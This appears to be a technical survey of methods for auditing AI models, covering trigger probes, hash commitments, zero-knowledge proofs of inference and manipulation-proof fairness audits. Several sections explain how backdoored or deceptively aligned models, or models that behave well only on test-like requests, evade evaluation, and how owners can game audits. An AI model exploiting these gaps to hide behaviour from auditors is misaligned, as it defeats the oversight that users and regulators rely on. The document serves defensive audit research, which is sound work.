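That is a lot, since an auditor who can judge answers from real use needs only about 740 of them for the same precision and doesn't need a probe. A probe is worth considering when the auditor can run it on real requests but cannot judge the answers, perhaps for privacy reasons.

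The proof also has a gap that matters most when the trigger is rare in tests. The auditor measures harm separately on inputs with and without an alarm, but the proof treats each group as if it contained all the samples. If one test input in 100,000 contains the trigger, 61,700 tests contain 0.6 triggers on average, far too few to measure how the model responds to it. Nearly all the alarms are then false. The proof's correction for false alarms leaves out how common each group is. For a probe that is 90% accurate both on inputs with the trigger and on inputs without it, the correction is exact only if half of the inputs contain the trigger. If a model always does harm at the trigger and never elsewhere, the formula would estimate the rate of harm at the trigger as about 0.01%, even with unlimited samples. The auditor would then report almost no harm even if 30% of real requests contained the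 trigger.

Even a correct formula needs the right values of α₀ and α₁. An auditor can measure α₁ only on inputs known to contain a trigger, and an auditor who had such inputs for the system under audit would already have found its hidden behaviour. In practice, the auditor has to estimate α₁ on other systems, such as models in which researchers planted triggers, and the audited system may represent its hidden behaviour quite differently. Suppose the probe detects 90% of triggers in the researchers' models but only 10% in the audited system, the same as its rate of false alarms. The alarm rate is then 10% however common the trigger is. The auditor computes p = (0.10 − 0.10)/0.8 = 0, and collecting more samples only makes the auditor more confident in this wrong answer.

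The obfuscation result of Christiano and colleagues is the extreme case. In their game, γ measures how much better than chance a probe can tell a trigger from an ordinary input. For the circuits in their proof, every efficient probe has a γ close to zero, however well it works on other systems.

### Planted triggers and learned behaviour

These theorems prove that somebody could build a model with hidden behaviour that no efficient evaluator can find. They don't estimate how often training produces hidden behaviour that nobody planted.

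Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it sees signs of being in training and to stop when those signs are missing. In the analogy, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is the deceptive one, and x* is an input on which f* does not cooperate. But their defence relies on the trigger having been chosen at random. When the behaviour arises in training, the trigger depends on the training data and the design of the network. New models trained on the suspect model's answers might then learn the same behaviour, since a similar process produced it. They think a mechanistic defence that could recognise how the model detects that it is in training would be more likely to carry over to deceptive alignment.

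They also think ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, although a trained network can be hard to read in a looser sense. An auditor may also know more than the defender in the game, who sees only the finished model. In their proof about circuits, anyone with the original key from which the attacker built the model could easily find the trigger. The records and data from a training run might similarly help an auditor find behaviour that arose during training.

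Behaviour learned without a secret key has to depend on cues that the model can detect in its input. An auditor who reproduces those cues will see the behaviour, so the difficulty is knowing what they are. But the behaviour could depend on a cue that nobody can fake in advance, such as the solution to a famous unsolved mathematical problem.

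## Holding the system to its answers and the owner to the model

A model with a hidden trigger is still a fixed function, because it always gives the same answer to the same request. The auditor's job is harder if the system can adapt each answer to its earlier ones, or if the owner can change the model after the audit. Using cryptography and carefully ordering the steps of the audit can prevent much of this, and the resources needed to do so for language models have fallen quickly.

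### Answers invented during the test

The linearity test checks that the answers for two random strings x and y add up to the answer for x + y. A system with memory can pass every round without computing any function. It answers x and y with separate coin tosses, then answers x + y with the sum of the two tosses. Changing the order of the questions doesn't help, because any two of the three strings add up to the third, so the system can always make its last answer fit.

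An auditor who kept all the answers could detect this trick. Sixty rounds on 100-bit strings use 120 strings chosen independently at random, and any 120 such strings satisfy at least 20 independent linear relations. Answers chosen by coin toss satisfy all these relations with probability at most 2^−20, or about one in a million. But a more careful system tosses a coin only when its earlier answers don't determine the new one, and otherwise gives the answer they imply. Its answers always agree with some parity, so comparing them can't reveal a fault. By the end of the session it has settled on one parity, but nothing forces it to use that parity afterwards.

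The theorem behind the linearity test applies to a table of 2^100 answers that is fixed before the first question. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser's distinction between fixed answers and an adaptive prover therefore matters for every protocol that spot-checks a long object, because the verifier needs some reason to believe that the object was fixed before questioning began.

### Copies that cannot communicate

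Suppose the auditor can run two copies of the system and keep them from communicating. In each round, the auditor asks copy A about x, y and x + y, then picks one of the three strings at random and asks copy B about that string only. The auditor wipes B's memory before every round and uses settings that make B always give the same answer to the same question. The system fails the round if A's answers for x and y don't sum to its answer for x + y, or if B's answer differs from A's answer for the same string.

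B sees one question at a time and remembers nothing, so its answers come from a fixed function. If this function differs from every linear function on at least a share ε of inputs, B's answers for the three strings would fail to add up with probability at least ε. When that happens, either A's answers also fail to add up, which the auditor sees, or the copies disagree on at least one of the three strings, and the auditor picks such a string with probability at least 1/3. Each round therefore exposes the system with probability at least ε/3. For ε = 5%, the auditor needs 179 rounds of four questions, or 716 questions, for 95% confidence. A system known to be a fixed function needs about 60 rounds, or 180 questions.

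This argument holds no matter how much the copies can compute or what strategy they share from the start, but only if no information passes between them during the test. A shared cache, a log that both can read, or a delay that one can cause and the other can notice might carry a few bits. An auditor can look for such channels if it runs the weights on its own machines, but if it reaches both copies through the owner's servers, it has to rely on the owner's claim that they are separate.

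### Committing to every answer in advance

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits, in such a way that nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same output. With a *hash tree*, an owner can use it to commit to a long list of answers by sending a single short string. For four answers a₁ to a₄ and a hash function H, the owner computes:

- h₁ = H(a₁), h₂ = H(a₂), h₃ = H(a₃), h₄ = H(a₄)
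- h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)
- root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The owner sends the root to the auditor. If the auditor then asks for the third answer, the owner sends a₃ along with h₄ and h₁₂. The auditor hashes a₃ to get h₃, hashes h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₄, hashes h₁₂ with h₃₄, and checks that the result is the root. To pass off a different answer as a₃, the owner would need two different inputs with the same hash at one of these steps.

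A tree over a million answers has 20 levels, so the owner can prove any one answer with 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. If the answers are only yes or no, the auditor could work out a₄ from h₄ by hashing both possibilities. To prevent this, the owner adds a secret random number to each answer before hashing it.

Once the auditor has the root, the linearity test works again for the committed table, which could contain the answers for all 20-bit strings. But soundness is now computational, meaning that it holds only against provers with limited computing power. A protocol of this kind is called an *argument*. Different inputs with the same hash must exist, because there are more possible inputs than outputs, and an owner who could find them could open the same root in different ways and adapt its answers as before. For a good 256-bit hash function, finding two such inputs takes about 2^128 attempts.

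The owner also has to compute every answer on the list, which it can do for a million requests but not for everything a user might type. The root doesn't show where the answers came from, so an owner could fill the list with invented ones, and the auditor would learn only that nobody had changed them since.

### Choosing what to check afterwards

An auditor with a small budget can judge only some of the committed answers, and should choose which ones after the owner has committed. Suppose 1% of 10,000 answers are false. If the auditor then picks 300 at random, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of them is false. An owner who knew the 300 in advance could answer those correctly and give false answers to all the others.

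This works only if the owner cannot predict the choice. If the two sides don't trust each other to choose, they can use a public source of random numbers, such as the lottery results that Couteau and colleagues suggest. Somebody must also be able to confirm that the commitment came before the choice.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya applies the same order to whole data centres, as part of a possible agreement between rival states. Devices on the network cables record the traffic and give the verifier only signed hashes. The verifier can later demand that the operator enter a random subset of the records into a sealed environment, which checks them and discloses only what the two sides agreed on beforehand. Cankaya expects sparse sampling to be enough, because a cheat who needs to stay hidden must pass every check. But a mismatch can also come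 from a hardware fault, so the two sides need an agreed way to tell faults from cheating. The scheme also relies on guards and inspections to ensure that no traffic bypasses the devices.

Some protocols derive the random choice from a hash of the commitment, so that anyone can check the result later without having taken part. The owner can then try one commitment after another until the choice misses every fault. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system for proving which language model produced an answer, and allows for 2^64 such attempts. To keep the owner's overall chance of success below 2^−40, each attempt must have a chance of no more than about 2^−104. That takes 105 random checks if each has an even chance of finding a fault. 51 checks are enough if the random numbers come from outside, the owner gets at most 2^30 attempts, and an overall chance of 2^−20 is acceptable.

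### Hiding which answers count

An auditor's questions can reveal what it is looking for. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to find fraudulent advertisements. According to the report, Meta ran the same searches and deleted the fraudulent advertisements it found, which made the problem look smaller than it was.

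In a small audit, a few false answers can change the result. If the audit covers 200 people from each of two groups, changing two decisions reduces the gap between the groups' selection rates by a percentage point. Godinot, Azogagh and their colleagues propose having the owner commit to decisions about a larger set of people. The auditor then looks up a random subset by *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method for reading entries in a database without revealing which ones. Because the owner doesn't know which decisions the auditor will check, it has to falsify some throughout the larger set to change the result.

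With 2,000 people in the larger set, their formula gives 220 false decisions for an owner who is one point over the limit and wants a 95% chance of passing. Their theorem shows that 220 are enough, but the owner may need fewer. If about half of each group is selected and the permitted gap is not too small, a normal approximation suggests that about 85 would be enough.

To catch false answers, the auditor includes some people whose real decisions it already knows, for example from using the public service. Suppose there are five such people, and the owner has an 80% chance of failing to recognise each one. The auditor then has a 2% chance of catching at least one false decision if two of 400 are false, and a 16% chance if 85 of 2,000 are false. Raising the 16% to 95% would take 87 such people.

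### Every model that fits the record

An owner who has answered truthfully can still deploy a different model afterwards. The auditor has a record of the answers and could repeat the questions, so the new model has to answer those the same way, but it can differ on everything else.

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) defines what an audit must achieve in this situation. The auditor knows that the owner will choose a model from a class H, such as all linear classifiers. After the audit, the owner can switch to any model in H that agrees with the recorded answers. Let μ(h) be the audited property of model h, such as the gap between two groups' selection rates. The audit is *manipulation-proof* to within ε if its estimate is within ε of μ(h) for every model h the owner can switch to.

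A random sample can give an accurate estimate and still fail this requirement. Suppose one group has 800 applicants, the auditor checks 400 of them at random, and all decisions about the other group are fixed. The estimated selection rate will probably be within about five percentage points of the true one. But the owner can reverse any decision about the 400 unchecked applicants, so the rate after the audit can lie anywhere in a range 50 percentage points wide.

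If the class of allowed models is simple enough, a few questions can determine all of a model's decisions. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants and may only use a cut-off on their credit scores. The auditor can find the cut-off by binary search with 14 questions. Every cut-off that agrees with the answers then leads to the same 10,000 decisions.

For a finite class of |H| models, Yan and Zhang describe a strategy that needs at most on the order of ln|H|/ε² questions, and prove that no deterministic strategy needs fewer in the worst case. It picks each question to minimise the number of further questions needed in the worst case. Even approximating that number is computationally infeasible under standard assumptions, so they also give a faster randomised strategy. The randomised strategy uses a learning algorithm that predicts the decisions of any model in the class with at most M mistakes,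 and needs more questions than the optimal strategy by a factor on the order of M · log(|H|M/δ) · log|X|, where |X| is the number of possible inputs and δ is the permitted probability of failure.

These bounds are useless for a class that contains every possible way of deciding the 10,000 cases. In that class ln|H| is about 6,900, so at ε = 0.05 the first bound is in the millions, far more than the number of cases. No cleverer strategy exists for such classes, as Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues showed in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024). A gap in selection rates can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, a range of width 2. After the audit, the range still open to the owner has width

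2 − (share of group A audited) − (share of group B audited).

If an auditor asks about 3,000 people out of a million, in proportion to the size of each group, the width is 1.994. The formula depends only on how many people from each group the auditor asks about, so choosing them cleverly within a group is no better than choosing them at random. To reduce the width to 0.1, the auditor could ask about 95% of each group.

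A limit on what the model can memorise helps only if the auditor chooses questions that exploit it. Suppose there are 1,000 people, 300 of them in group A, and the model can select any set of up to 500. If the auditor asks about 300 people in proportion to group size and the model selects none of them, the remaining width is 1.4, the same as without the limit. If the auditor instead asks about all 300 members of group A and the model selects none of them, the width is 0.71, compared with 1 without the limit.

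Godinot and colleagues also measured the range for real types of model, using three datasets about people and audits that covered a tenth of each. Linear models left only a narrow range on the two larger datasets. Tree-based models, which can memorise arbitrary labels, left nearly the full range on two of the three. Large neural networks can memorise too, so knowing only that the owner uses one barely narrows the range for an auditor.

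Even an auditor who knew exactly which decisions the owner wanted to change could not prevent all of the damage. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) counts the rejections in the favoured group and the selections in the other group, because reversing any of these would widen the gap. If there are N such decisions and the auditor can check B people, the owner can widen the gap by at least (N − B)/s, where s is the size of the larger group.

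Suppose each group has 500 people, and the model selects 50% of one and 40% of the other. Then N is 250 + 200 = 450. If an auditor spends 300 checks on those 450 decisions, the owner can still widen the gap by 30 points, from 10 to 40. These 300 people would also give a very distorted picture of the model. If the auditor instead takes 150 people from each group and requires the gap in the sample to be within two points of the true gap, the owner can widen the gap by 56 points. The sample that best protects against a swap is therefore different from the one that best describes the current model. Verma and colleagues assume that the owner can build any model that agrees with the record. In their experiments with logistic regression and neural networks, the gap grew by less than the bound.

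### Updates and altered answers

Owners also have ordinary reasons to change a model. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, object that an owner who must keep all the audited answers, as Yan and Zhang require, can hardly change the model at all. They propose that the owner declare a class of models it might switch to. The auditor then looks for models in this class with the same gap in selection rates as the audited one.

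The number of samples this takes depends on the *SP dimension* of the declared class. This dimension reflects how many patterns of decisions the class can produce across the two groups, and it is never larger than the VC dimension. If the SP dimension is d, the auditor needs at least on the order of d/ε² samples, and that many times a logarithmic factor is enough. For classes with infinite VC dimension, no number of samples is enough.

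If the owner declares a list of 1,000 models, the bound of (18/ε²) · ln(8 × 1,000/δ) comes to about 86,000 samples for ε = δ = 0.05. A fresh audit of one new model to the same precision takes about 770 people from each group. The bound may be higher than necessary, but unless the owner updates the model very often, auditing each new version seems to take fewer samples overall.

An owner can also falsify answers during the audit itself. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) let the auditor ask about one person from each group at a time and learn only how the decisions differ. This reveals less about the model, so the owner has less reason to fear that the auditor will copy it. Let s be the largest number of comparisons where the owner can change any one result, leave the others unchanged, and stay within the class. Let D be the class's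 Daniely–Shwartz dimension, a counterpart of the VC dimension for answers with more than two values. To predict all but a share ε of comparisons, the auditor needs at least on the order of max(D, min(s, 1/ε)) questions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, min(s, D/ε) questions are enough.

Now suppose the owner falsifies each answer with probability at most p. The auditor replaces each question with R similar ones and takes the most common answer. If a similar question has a different correct answer with probability up to ρ, each reply misleads the auditor with probability at most β = p + ρ − pρ, and

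R = 2 ln(2N/δ)/(1 − 2β)²

is enough, where N is the number of questions needed without falsification. With N = 1,000, p = 20%, ρ = 10% and δ = 5%, R is 110, so the auditor needs 110,000 questions. The formula works only if β is below one half. Ajarra and Basu assume that p and ρ are each below one half, which isn't sufficient, since 30% for both makes β 51%. The result also doesn't cover an owner who falsifies most answers, so it falls short of soundness, which must hold whatever the prover does.

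### Proving which model gave an answer

If the owner commits to the model before the audit, the certificate can apply only to that model. The auditor's 3,000 random tests are then as informative as they would be for a model that nobody could change. Customers still need a way to check that their answers come from the committed model.

When the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can hash the file and run the request again. When they are secret, the owner can use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure with an insurer that uses a model to justify decisions on claims. The insurer publishes a commitment to its model, and the model passes an audit. Each customer then receives a decision with a proof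 that the committed model reached it from the customer's own data.

A chatbot's owner has to commit to more than the weights. Song's commitment also covers the precision of the arithmetic, the hidden instructions the owner adds to each request and the rule for choosing the next word, because changing any of these can change the answers. An owner may be tempted to make such changes just to save money. Song's examples include sending requests to a cheaper model when demand is high, dropping the earlier part of a conversation and reusing an old answer to a similar request.

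These proofs take much less time for language models than they once seemed to. *DiFR* (2025) gives a proving time of 803 seconds per pass for zkLLM, a 2024 system, on a model with 13 billion parameters, and repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days. That estimate counts the full 803 seconds for every token, but one pass can check all the tokens of a finished text. *Sable* (2026) puts zkLLM's proving time at 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter per token, which is 0.39 seconds per token for this model. At that rate, 2,000 tokens take about 13 minutes.

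The *Sable* system is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token, partly because of better hardware. For a model with 32 billion parameters, it would prove 2,000 tokens in 31 to 48 seconds, but it doesn't yet keep the weights secret. FlashProve does keep them secret, and takes about as long per active parameter. According to Song, FlashProve's proofs take 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server takes to read in the same text.

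Most such systems prove the computation of a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while real servers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. In long texts the two versions' outputs can diverge, and an honest owner may then be unable to prove an answer that its model gave. Song's system avoids this by checking random parts of the server's own computation and allowing for rounding errors. Producing a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics processor, and an ordinary processor can check such a proof in about ten milliseconds.

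By default, Song's checks tolerate errors in just under half of the computation. Song argues that realistic ways of saving money affect much more than that, since using a cheaper model makes every part of the computation wrong. But an owner who mixed the cheaper model with the original finely enough could stay below the limit. Reducing the tolerance to 10% raises the number of random checks from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the resources needed for the proof by about 6.6.

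*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) relies even more on spot checks. The owner commits to all intermediate values of a computation with a hash tree, then opens only selected paths through the network. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a complete zkLLM proof. But the proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and it reveals the weights along the opened paths.

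The owner doesn't have to prove every answer either. It can commit to all its answers as it gives them and let an auditor choose later which ones it must prove. If the owner used a different model for 1% of answers, 299 randomly chosen proofs would expose this with 95% probability. At the speed of *Sable*, these proofs would take two and a half to four hours for 2,000-token answers from a model with 32 billion parameters. Very rare swaps would probably still go undetected, just as very rare failures do.

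### Certified models that fail on new data

A commitment gives little protection if the owner makes it after seeing the audit data. Luck and colleagues show that such an owner can prepare the training data so that a model honestly trained on it passes the audit but fails elsewhere. One of their models was over 99% accurate on the audit data and less than 30% accurate on new data from the same distribution. The cryptography worked as intended, because the committed model had achieved the stated accuracy on the audit data. Simple statistical comparisons between the training data and the audit data did not reveal the attack.

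A study of nine published certification schemes found six at least partly vulnerable. For three of the six, that verdict depends on how an auditor would apply the scheme, because the papers suggest using public datasets but leave out details. Of the three schemes that resisted the attack, two keep checking the model's answers during deployment.

The auditor can prevent the attack by drawing the audit data after the commitment and independently of the model and its training data. Luck and colleagues prove that a pass then applies to new data from the same distribution, up to a small error. Once the owner has seen much of an audit set, the auditor can't safely reuse it for the next version of the model, so regular audits need a steady supply of new data.

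The auditor also has to limit how often an owner may submit a model. An owner who submitted 20 models, each with a new commitment, fresh tests and a 12% chance of a false pass, would have a 92% chance of getting at least one certificate.

### A committed model can still recognise a test

The owner can also commit to a system's memory, the notes it keeps between requests. If the notes are treated as part of the input, the system becomes a fixed function of the request and the notes. A customer can then verify that the certified model answered and that it used the right notes.

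None of this prevents the model from behaving differently under test. If it behaves well only on requests phrased like examination questions, the same weights produce both its good and its harmful answers, and the owner can give a valid proof for each. Song excludes such behaviour from the system's guarantees, and gives the example of a model that strategically shortens its own reasoning. A customer who receives a harmful answer can prove that it came from the certified model, which may help settle who is liable. But the auditor, who saw only answers to examination questions, could not have predicted that answer.

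## Letting the owner do most of the evaluation

Even if cryptography prevents the owner from switching models, somebody still has to judge the model's answers. An auditor working alone would have to judge about 6,500 answers to tell a usefulness rate of 60% from one of 58%, with a 5% chance of error each way. The owner can probably judge many more, but it has an interest in the result. Interactive proofs of proximity let the auditor use the owner's judgements without trusting them.

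### Proofs about objects too large to read

Ergün, Kumar and Rubinfeld introduced such proofs in 1999, in *Fast approximate PCPs*. In one of their examples, a company shows advertisers a list of the machines that have visited its website, but may have padded the list by repeating entries. Suppose the list has a million entries, and 50,000 machines appear on it twice. An advertiser would have to read about 7,700 random entries to have a 95% chance of finding a repeat.

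With the company's help, the advertiser can read far fewer entries. The advertiser picks a random position, reads the entry there, and asks the company where that entry is. If the machine appears once, the company can look up the position. If it appears twice, the company has to guess which of the two positions the advertiser picked, and will be wrong half the time. A tenth of the entries have a duplicate, so each question has a 5% chance of exposing the padding, and 59 questions give a 95% chance of exposing it. On a list 100 times as long with the same share of duplicates, an advertiser working alone would have to read ten times as many entries, but 59 questions to the company would still be enough.

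*Interactive proofs of proximity* (Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson, 2013) introduced the name and showed that such proofs exist for every property in NC, the class of properties that a computer can decide very quickly by dividing the work among many processors. For an object with n entries, the verifier reads about √n of them and exchanges about √n bits with the prover. Ignoring smaller factors, a trillion entries would require reading a million entries and exchanging a million bits. Goldreich explains that the verifier can read less if the prover sends more, as long as the product of the two stays around n. If the verifier reads only 10,000 of the trillion entries, the prover has to send about 100 million bits.

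The honest prover in these general protocols reads the whole object, but no owner can list a model's answers to every possible request. Amir, Goldreich and Rothblum, in *Doubly Sub-Linear Interactive Proofs of Proximity*, therefore look for proofs in which the honest prover also reads only a small part. Such proofs can exist only for properties that a verifier could test alone with few queries, because the verifier could play both parts itself. The share of ones in a long string is one property with such a proof. Auditors need this case because most evaluation criteria reduce to averages.

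For some claims about data, the owner can substantially reduce the auditor's work only by drawing far more samples than the auditor would need alone. Suppose an owner claims that its data are spread evenly over some unknown subset of a billion possible items. An auditor alone can test this with about a million samples. *Proving Natural Distribution Properties is Harder than Testing Them* (Herman and Rothblum, 2025) proves that any protocol that substantially reduces the number of samples the auditor needs requires an honest owner to draw a number proportional to the number of possible items, here a billion. The bound also applies to protocols that rely on cryptography, such as the one in *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (2024), which is sound only against owners with limited computing power.

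### The spot-check protocol

Suppose the owner claims that 60% of the model's answers are useful, and the auditor wants to reject the claim if the true rate is 58% or less. The tolerance gap g is then two percentage points. The simplest protocol that Couteau and colleagues describe works as follows:

1. The auditor draws 75,000 requests at random from real use and sends them to the owner.
2. The owner runs the model on every request, judges the answers, and sends back 75,000 labels, each "useful" or "not useful".
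3. The auditor rejects if fewer than 59.5% of the labels are "useful".
4. The auditor picks 300 of the requests at random, runs the model on them, judges the answers, and rejects if any of the owner's labels is wrong.

We assume for now that the auditor and an honest owner always judge an answer the same way. An honest owner with a true claim can then fail only at step 3, if the sample contains too few useful answers. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most exp(−2 × 75,000 × 0.005²), or 2.4%.

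If the true rate is 58%, then by the same inequality, the probability that more than 58.5% of the sampled answers are useful is at most 2.4%. If no more than 58.5% are useful, an owner who reports at least 59.5% must have given false labels to at least 1% of the records. The probability that the 300 rechecks miss all of these is at most 0.99^300, or 4.9%. A false claim therefore passes with probability at most 2.4% + 4.9%, or about 7%. This bound holds regardless of the owner's computing power, as long as the owner sends the labels before it can know which ones the auditor will recheck.

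The actual probability is closer to 1%. A sample from a model with a rate of 58% usually contains close to 58% useful answers, so the owner has to falsify about 1.5% of the labels to reach 59.5%. The probability that 300 rechecks miss all the false labels is 1.1%.

The auditor judges 300 answers instead of 6,500. The owner judges 75,000, more than eleven times what the auditor would have needed alone, so the protocol increases the total work and moves nearly all of it to the owner. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative here, and a normal approximation suggests that about 38,000 records would keep the sampling error within 2.4%.

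The saving grows as the gap shrinks. The table keeps the claim at 60% and scales the protocol to smaller gaps.

| Gap | Judgements by the auditor alone | Judgements by the owner | Rechecks by the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6,500 | 75,000 | 300 |
| 1 point | 26,000 | 300,000 | 600 |
| 0.5 points | 104,000 | 1,200,000 | 1,200 |

Halving the gap quadruples the owner's work but only doubles the number of rechecks. An auditor without help would also have to do four times as much work.

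### Sending a total instead of a list

Couteau and colleagues also give protocols in which the owner sends just the total number of useful answers instead of every label. The auditor can check this total by first picking a record at random, without telling the owner which. The owner then gives separate totals for the first and second halves of the list. The auditor checks that they add up to the original total and says which half contains the secret record. The owner splits that half in the same way, and they repeat this until only the secret record is left, which takes at most 17 splits. The auditor then judges that record's answer to check the label the owner claimed for it.

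Suppose the sample contains 43,500 useful answers and the owner claims 44,625, which is too high by 1,125, or 0.015 per record. The owner can divide this excess between the halves as it likes, but the auditor picks each half with a probability proportional to its size, so the expected excess per record stays at 0.015 after every split. For a single record the excess can only be −1, 0 or 1, so the last label is false with probability at least 1.5%. By following one such path, the auditor detects a false total at least as often as by rechecking one random record from a complete list.

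This is hardly worth doing for 75,000 records, because the full list of labels is about nine kilobytes. The saving matters when the gap g is much smaller, because the list grows as 1/g² and the number of paths only as 1/g.

### Claims about rare failures

An auditor working alone can accept a harm rate of 0.1% and reject one of 0.3% with 3,000 tests. If the protocol again splits the gap in half, an owner with a false claim may have to falsify only 0.1% of the labels. The auditor then needs 2,995 rechecks for a 95% chance of catching a false label, so the owner's help doesn't reduce the auditor's work. If the owner judged an unlimited number of records, it would have to falsify 0.2% of the labels. The auditor could then match the 3,000 tests' 12% chance of a false pass with 1,060 rechecks, which reduces the work by a factor of three at most.

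Telling 1% from 3% is a similar case. The gap is two points, as it was for the usefulness claim, and the auditor needs about 300 rechecks with help, but only about 500 tests without it. Sampling noise is small when the rate is close to zero, which makes testing alone cheaper, but it doesn't make false labels any easier to find. With a 5% chance of error each way, the spot-check protocol reduces the auditor's judgements by a factor of roughly

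1.8 p(1 − p)/g,

where p is the rate in question. The factor is about 22 for the usefulness claim and less than two for telling 1% from 3%. When the claim is that failures never happen, the number of clean tests an auditor needs already grows only as 1/g without any help.

The number of rechecks also depends on whether the owner would gain by overstating a rate or by understating it. Suppose an owner claims that at least 3% of answers include a safety warning, when only 1% do. At least two thirds of the answers it labels as having a warning must then lack one, and rechecking three of those exposes the owner with 96% probability. For the usefulness claim, the auditor can also recheck only records labelled "useful", because wrongly labelling an answer "not useful" would hurt the owner. This reduces the 300 rechecks to 177. But when an owner understates a harm rate, the false labels are among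 the 99.9% of records labelled "harmless", so the auditor has to recheck records from nearly the whole sample.

### What the owner's help cannot replace

When the claim is that harm is rare, no protocol can reduce the auditor's judgements much further, for the same reason as with an auditor searching alone for a trigger. Suppose the model is also harmful on a further, randomly chosen share of inputs just larger than g. The owner can behave as if it were not, and the auditor notices only by judging one of the answers to those inputs. The auditor therefore needs at least about 1/(3g) judgements, which is 167 when the gap g is 0.2 percentage points. Couteau and colleagues use the same kind of argument to prove that the number of judgements must grow as 1/g for claimed rates near one half.

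They also show that the auditor and an honest owner must together judge on the order of 1/g² answers when the rate is near one half. If fewer were enough, an auditor could do both jobs alone and judge fewer answers than the best possible test requires.

In any practical audit of a rate, such as how often a model's answers are useful, an honest owner runs some risk of failing, so a single failure does not prove the owner's claim false. A random sample from a model with a usefulness rate of 60% can, by very bad luck, contain no useful answers. An auditor who must never reject that model would have to accept even this sample, and would then also accept a model that is never useful. Couteau and colleagues prove that a protocol can avoid this problem only if the owner and auditor together read a fixed share of all possible inputs.

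When the requests come from a real population, the auditor also has to collect enough of them. Suppose every request is either easy or hard, and everybody knows that the model always answers the easy ones usefully and never the hard ones. The usefulness rate is then the share of easy requests. If that share is 58%, the owner can still send exactly the messages that an honest owner would send if it were 60%, so the auditor learns nothing from them and has to rely on the requests it has drawn itself. Telling the two shares apart takes about 6,500 requests, as it would without the owner's help, although here nobody has to judge any answers. In general, the number of fresh samples must grow as 1/g² when the rate is well away from 0 and 1.

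The spot-check protocol uses many more than this minimum. The auditor has to collect 75,000 requests instead of 6,500 to avoid 6,200 judgements, which is worthwhile only if a judgement costs at least eleven times as much as a request. It could easily be worthwhile when doctors read the answers and the requests come from a server log, but probably not when a program does the judging.

### Generated requests and public seeds

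The auditor can avoid collecting requests by using a generator, a program that turns a string of random bits into a request. Anyone who runs it on the same bits gets the same request, so the auditor can send the owner a short *seed* from which both can compute all 75,000 bit strings. The owner generates every request, while the auditor generates only the 300 it rechecks. The number of requests the auditor generates therefore grows as 1/g instead of 1/g².

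The seed can be as short as two random numbers, α and β. The j-th string is then αj + β, computed in a finite number system large enough that any string can appear. Any two of the strings are independent, but larger groups are not, so the auditor has to replace Hoeffding's inequality with Chebyshev's, which is weaker. With 75,000 records, Chebyshev's inequality limits the sampling error only to 13%, and the owner would have to judge about 420,000 records to lower that limit to 2.4%. A longer seed that makes all the strings independent lets the auditor keep using Hoeffding's inequality.

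If the seed is public, several auditors can use the same work by the owner. The auditors and the owner first agree on every part of the claim and on how to turn a public value into random strings. The value must become public only after they agree. It might be a lottery result or the output of a random beacon, a service that regularly publishes unpredictable numbers. Couteau and colleagues argue that a lottery is a natural choice because anyone who could rig it would have a more profitable use for that ability.

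The owner evaluates the model once on the resulting requests, and each auditor then rechecks a few hundred labels. One set of requests can also serve several criteria. For k criteria, a gap of g and a probability δ that the sample is misleading on any of them, it is enough if the owner runs the model on

8 ln(2k/δ)/g²

requests. With g = 0.02 and δ = 5%, this comes to about 74,000 requests for one criterion, 120,000 for ten and 166,000 for a hundred. The owner can reuse the answers, but each criterion that depends on human judgement needs its own judgements.

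Each auditor still has to choose its rechecks privately and after the owner has fixed the labels, so it cannot use the public value to make that choice.

If auditors share a sample that happens to be misleading, they will probably all reach the same wrong result. Their rechecks are independent, so an owner who falsified 1% of the labels would almost certainly fail at least one of twenty audits. This helps if the auditors pool their findings. But if each auditor issues its own certificate and has a 5% chance of missing the false labels, the owner has a 64% chance of getting at least one certificate. Doubling the rechecks to 600 per auditor brings that chance below 5%.

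When the requests come from real use, auditors can share the owner's work only if they all trust whoever collected the requests. Generated requests don't require that trust, but the certificate then covers only the generator's distribution, which may differ from real use.

### When the judges disagree

Careful judges often disagree about whether an answer is useful. If the auditor's and the owner's judges disagree on 1% of answers, there is a 95% chance that the auditor's 300 rechecks will include at least one disagreement, which is enough for the spot-check protocol to reject an honest owner.

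Couteau and colleagues allow for this with two numbers. The judges' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, may differ by any amount on a share ρ of cases and by at most γ on the rest. Their average scores can then differ by at most

κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ.

For yes-or-no labels γ is zero, so κ is simply the share of cases on which the judges disagree.

Suppose that share, κ, is 3%, and that the auditor's judges would find 57% of all answers useful. The owner's judges might find 60% useful if they are more generous in every disputed case, or 54% if they are stricter in every one. Because the auditor has no access to the owner's judges, an owner in the second situation can send the labels that an honest owner would have sent in the first, and the auditor cannot tell the difference. An auditor who accepts a true claim of 60% must therefore also accept that claim when the owner's judges would find only 54%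 useful. No number of tests lets the auditor reject the claim unless the rate the owner's judges would find is more than six points, or 2κ, below the claimed rate.

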